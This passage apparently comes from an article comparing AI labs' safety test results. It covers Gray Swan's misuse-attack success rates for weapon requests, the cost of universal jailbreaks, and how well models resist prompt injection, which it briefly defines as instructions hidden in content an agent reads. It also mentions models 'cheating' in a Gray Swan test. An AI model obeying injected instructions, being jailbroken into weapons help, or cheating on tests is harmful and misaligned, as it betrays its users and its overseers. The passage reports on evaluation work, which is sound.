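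For misuse, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single attempt to get help with a chemical or biological weapon succeeds. The rates were 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Google's rates were two to four times as high, a much smaller gap than the factor of 46 or more that FAR.AI's estimates implied in July. Google may have improved its safeguards a good deal between its two tested models, but the figures can't establish how much, because one set measures the success rate of a single attempt and the other the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Low rates are also less reassuring than they look, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

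Google came first on a third kind of test, which measured resistance to prompt injection. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, so that it works for the attacker instead of its user. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reports that two Gemini 4 models were the least likely to be compromised within 15 attacks, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. A model from Nvidia was the most likely, at 94.3%. A company that wants an agent to read its customers' emails might reasonably prefer Google on these results, despite its lower grade in the index.

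Gray Swan has conflicts of interest of its own. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and an OpenAI model cheated the least in Gray Swan's test. There is no evidence that his role affected the result, and Gray Swan has published bad results for Nvidia, a partner with which it is developing 12 further benchmarks. But only Gray Swan can see the private test questions, so another organisation would have to write its own test to check OpenAI's result.
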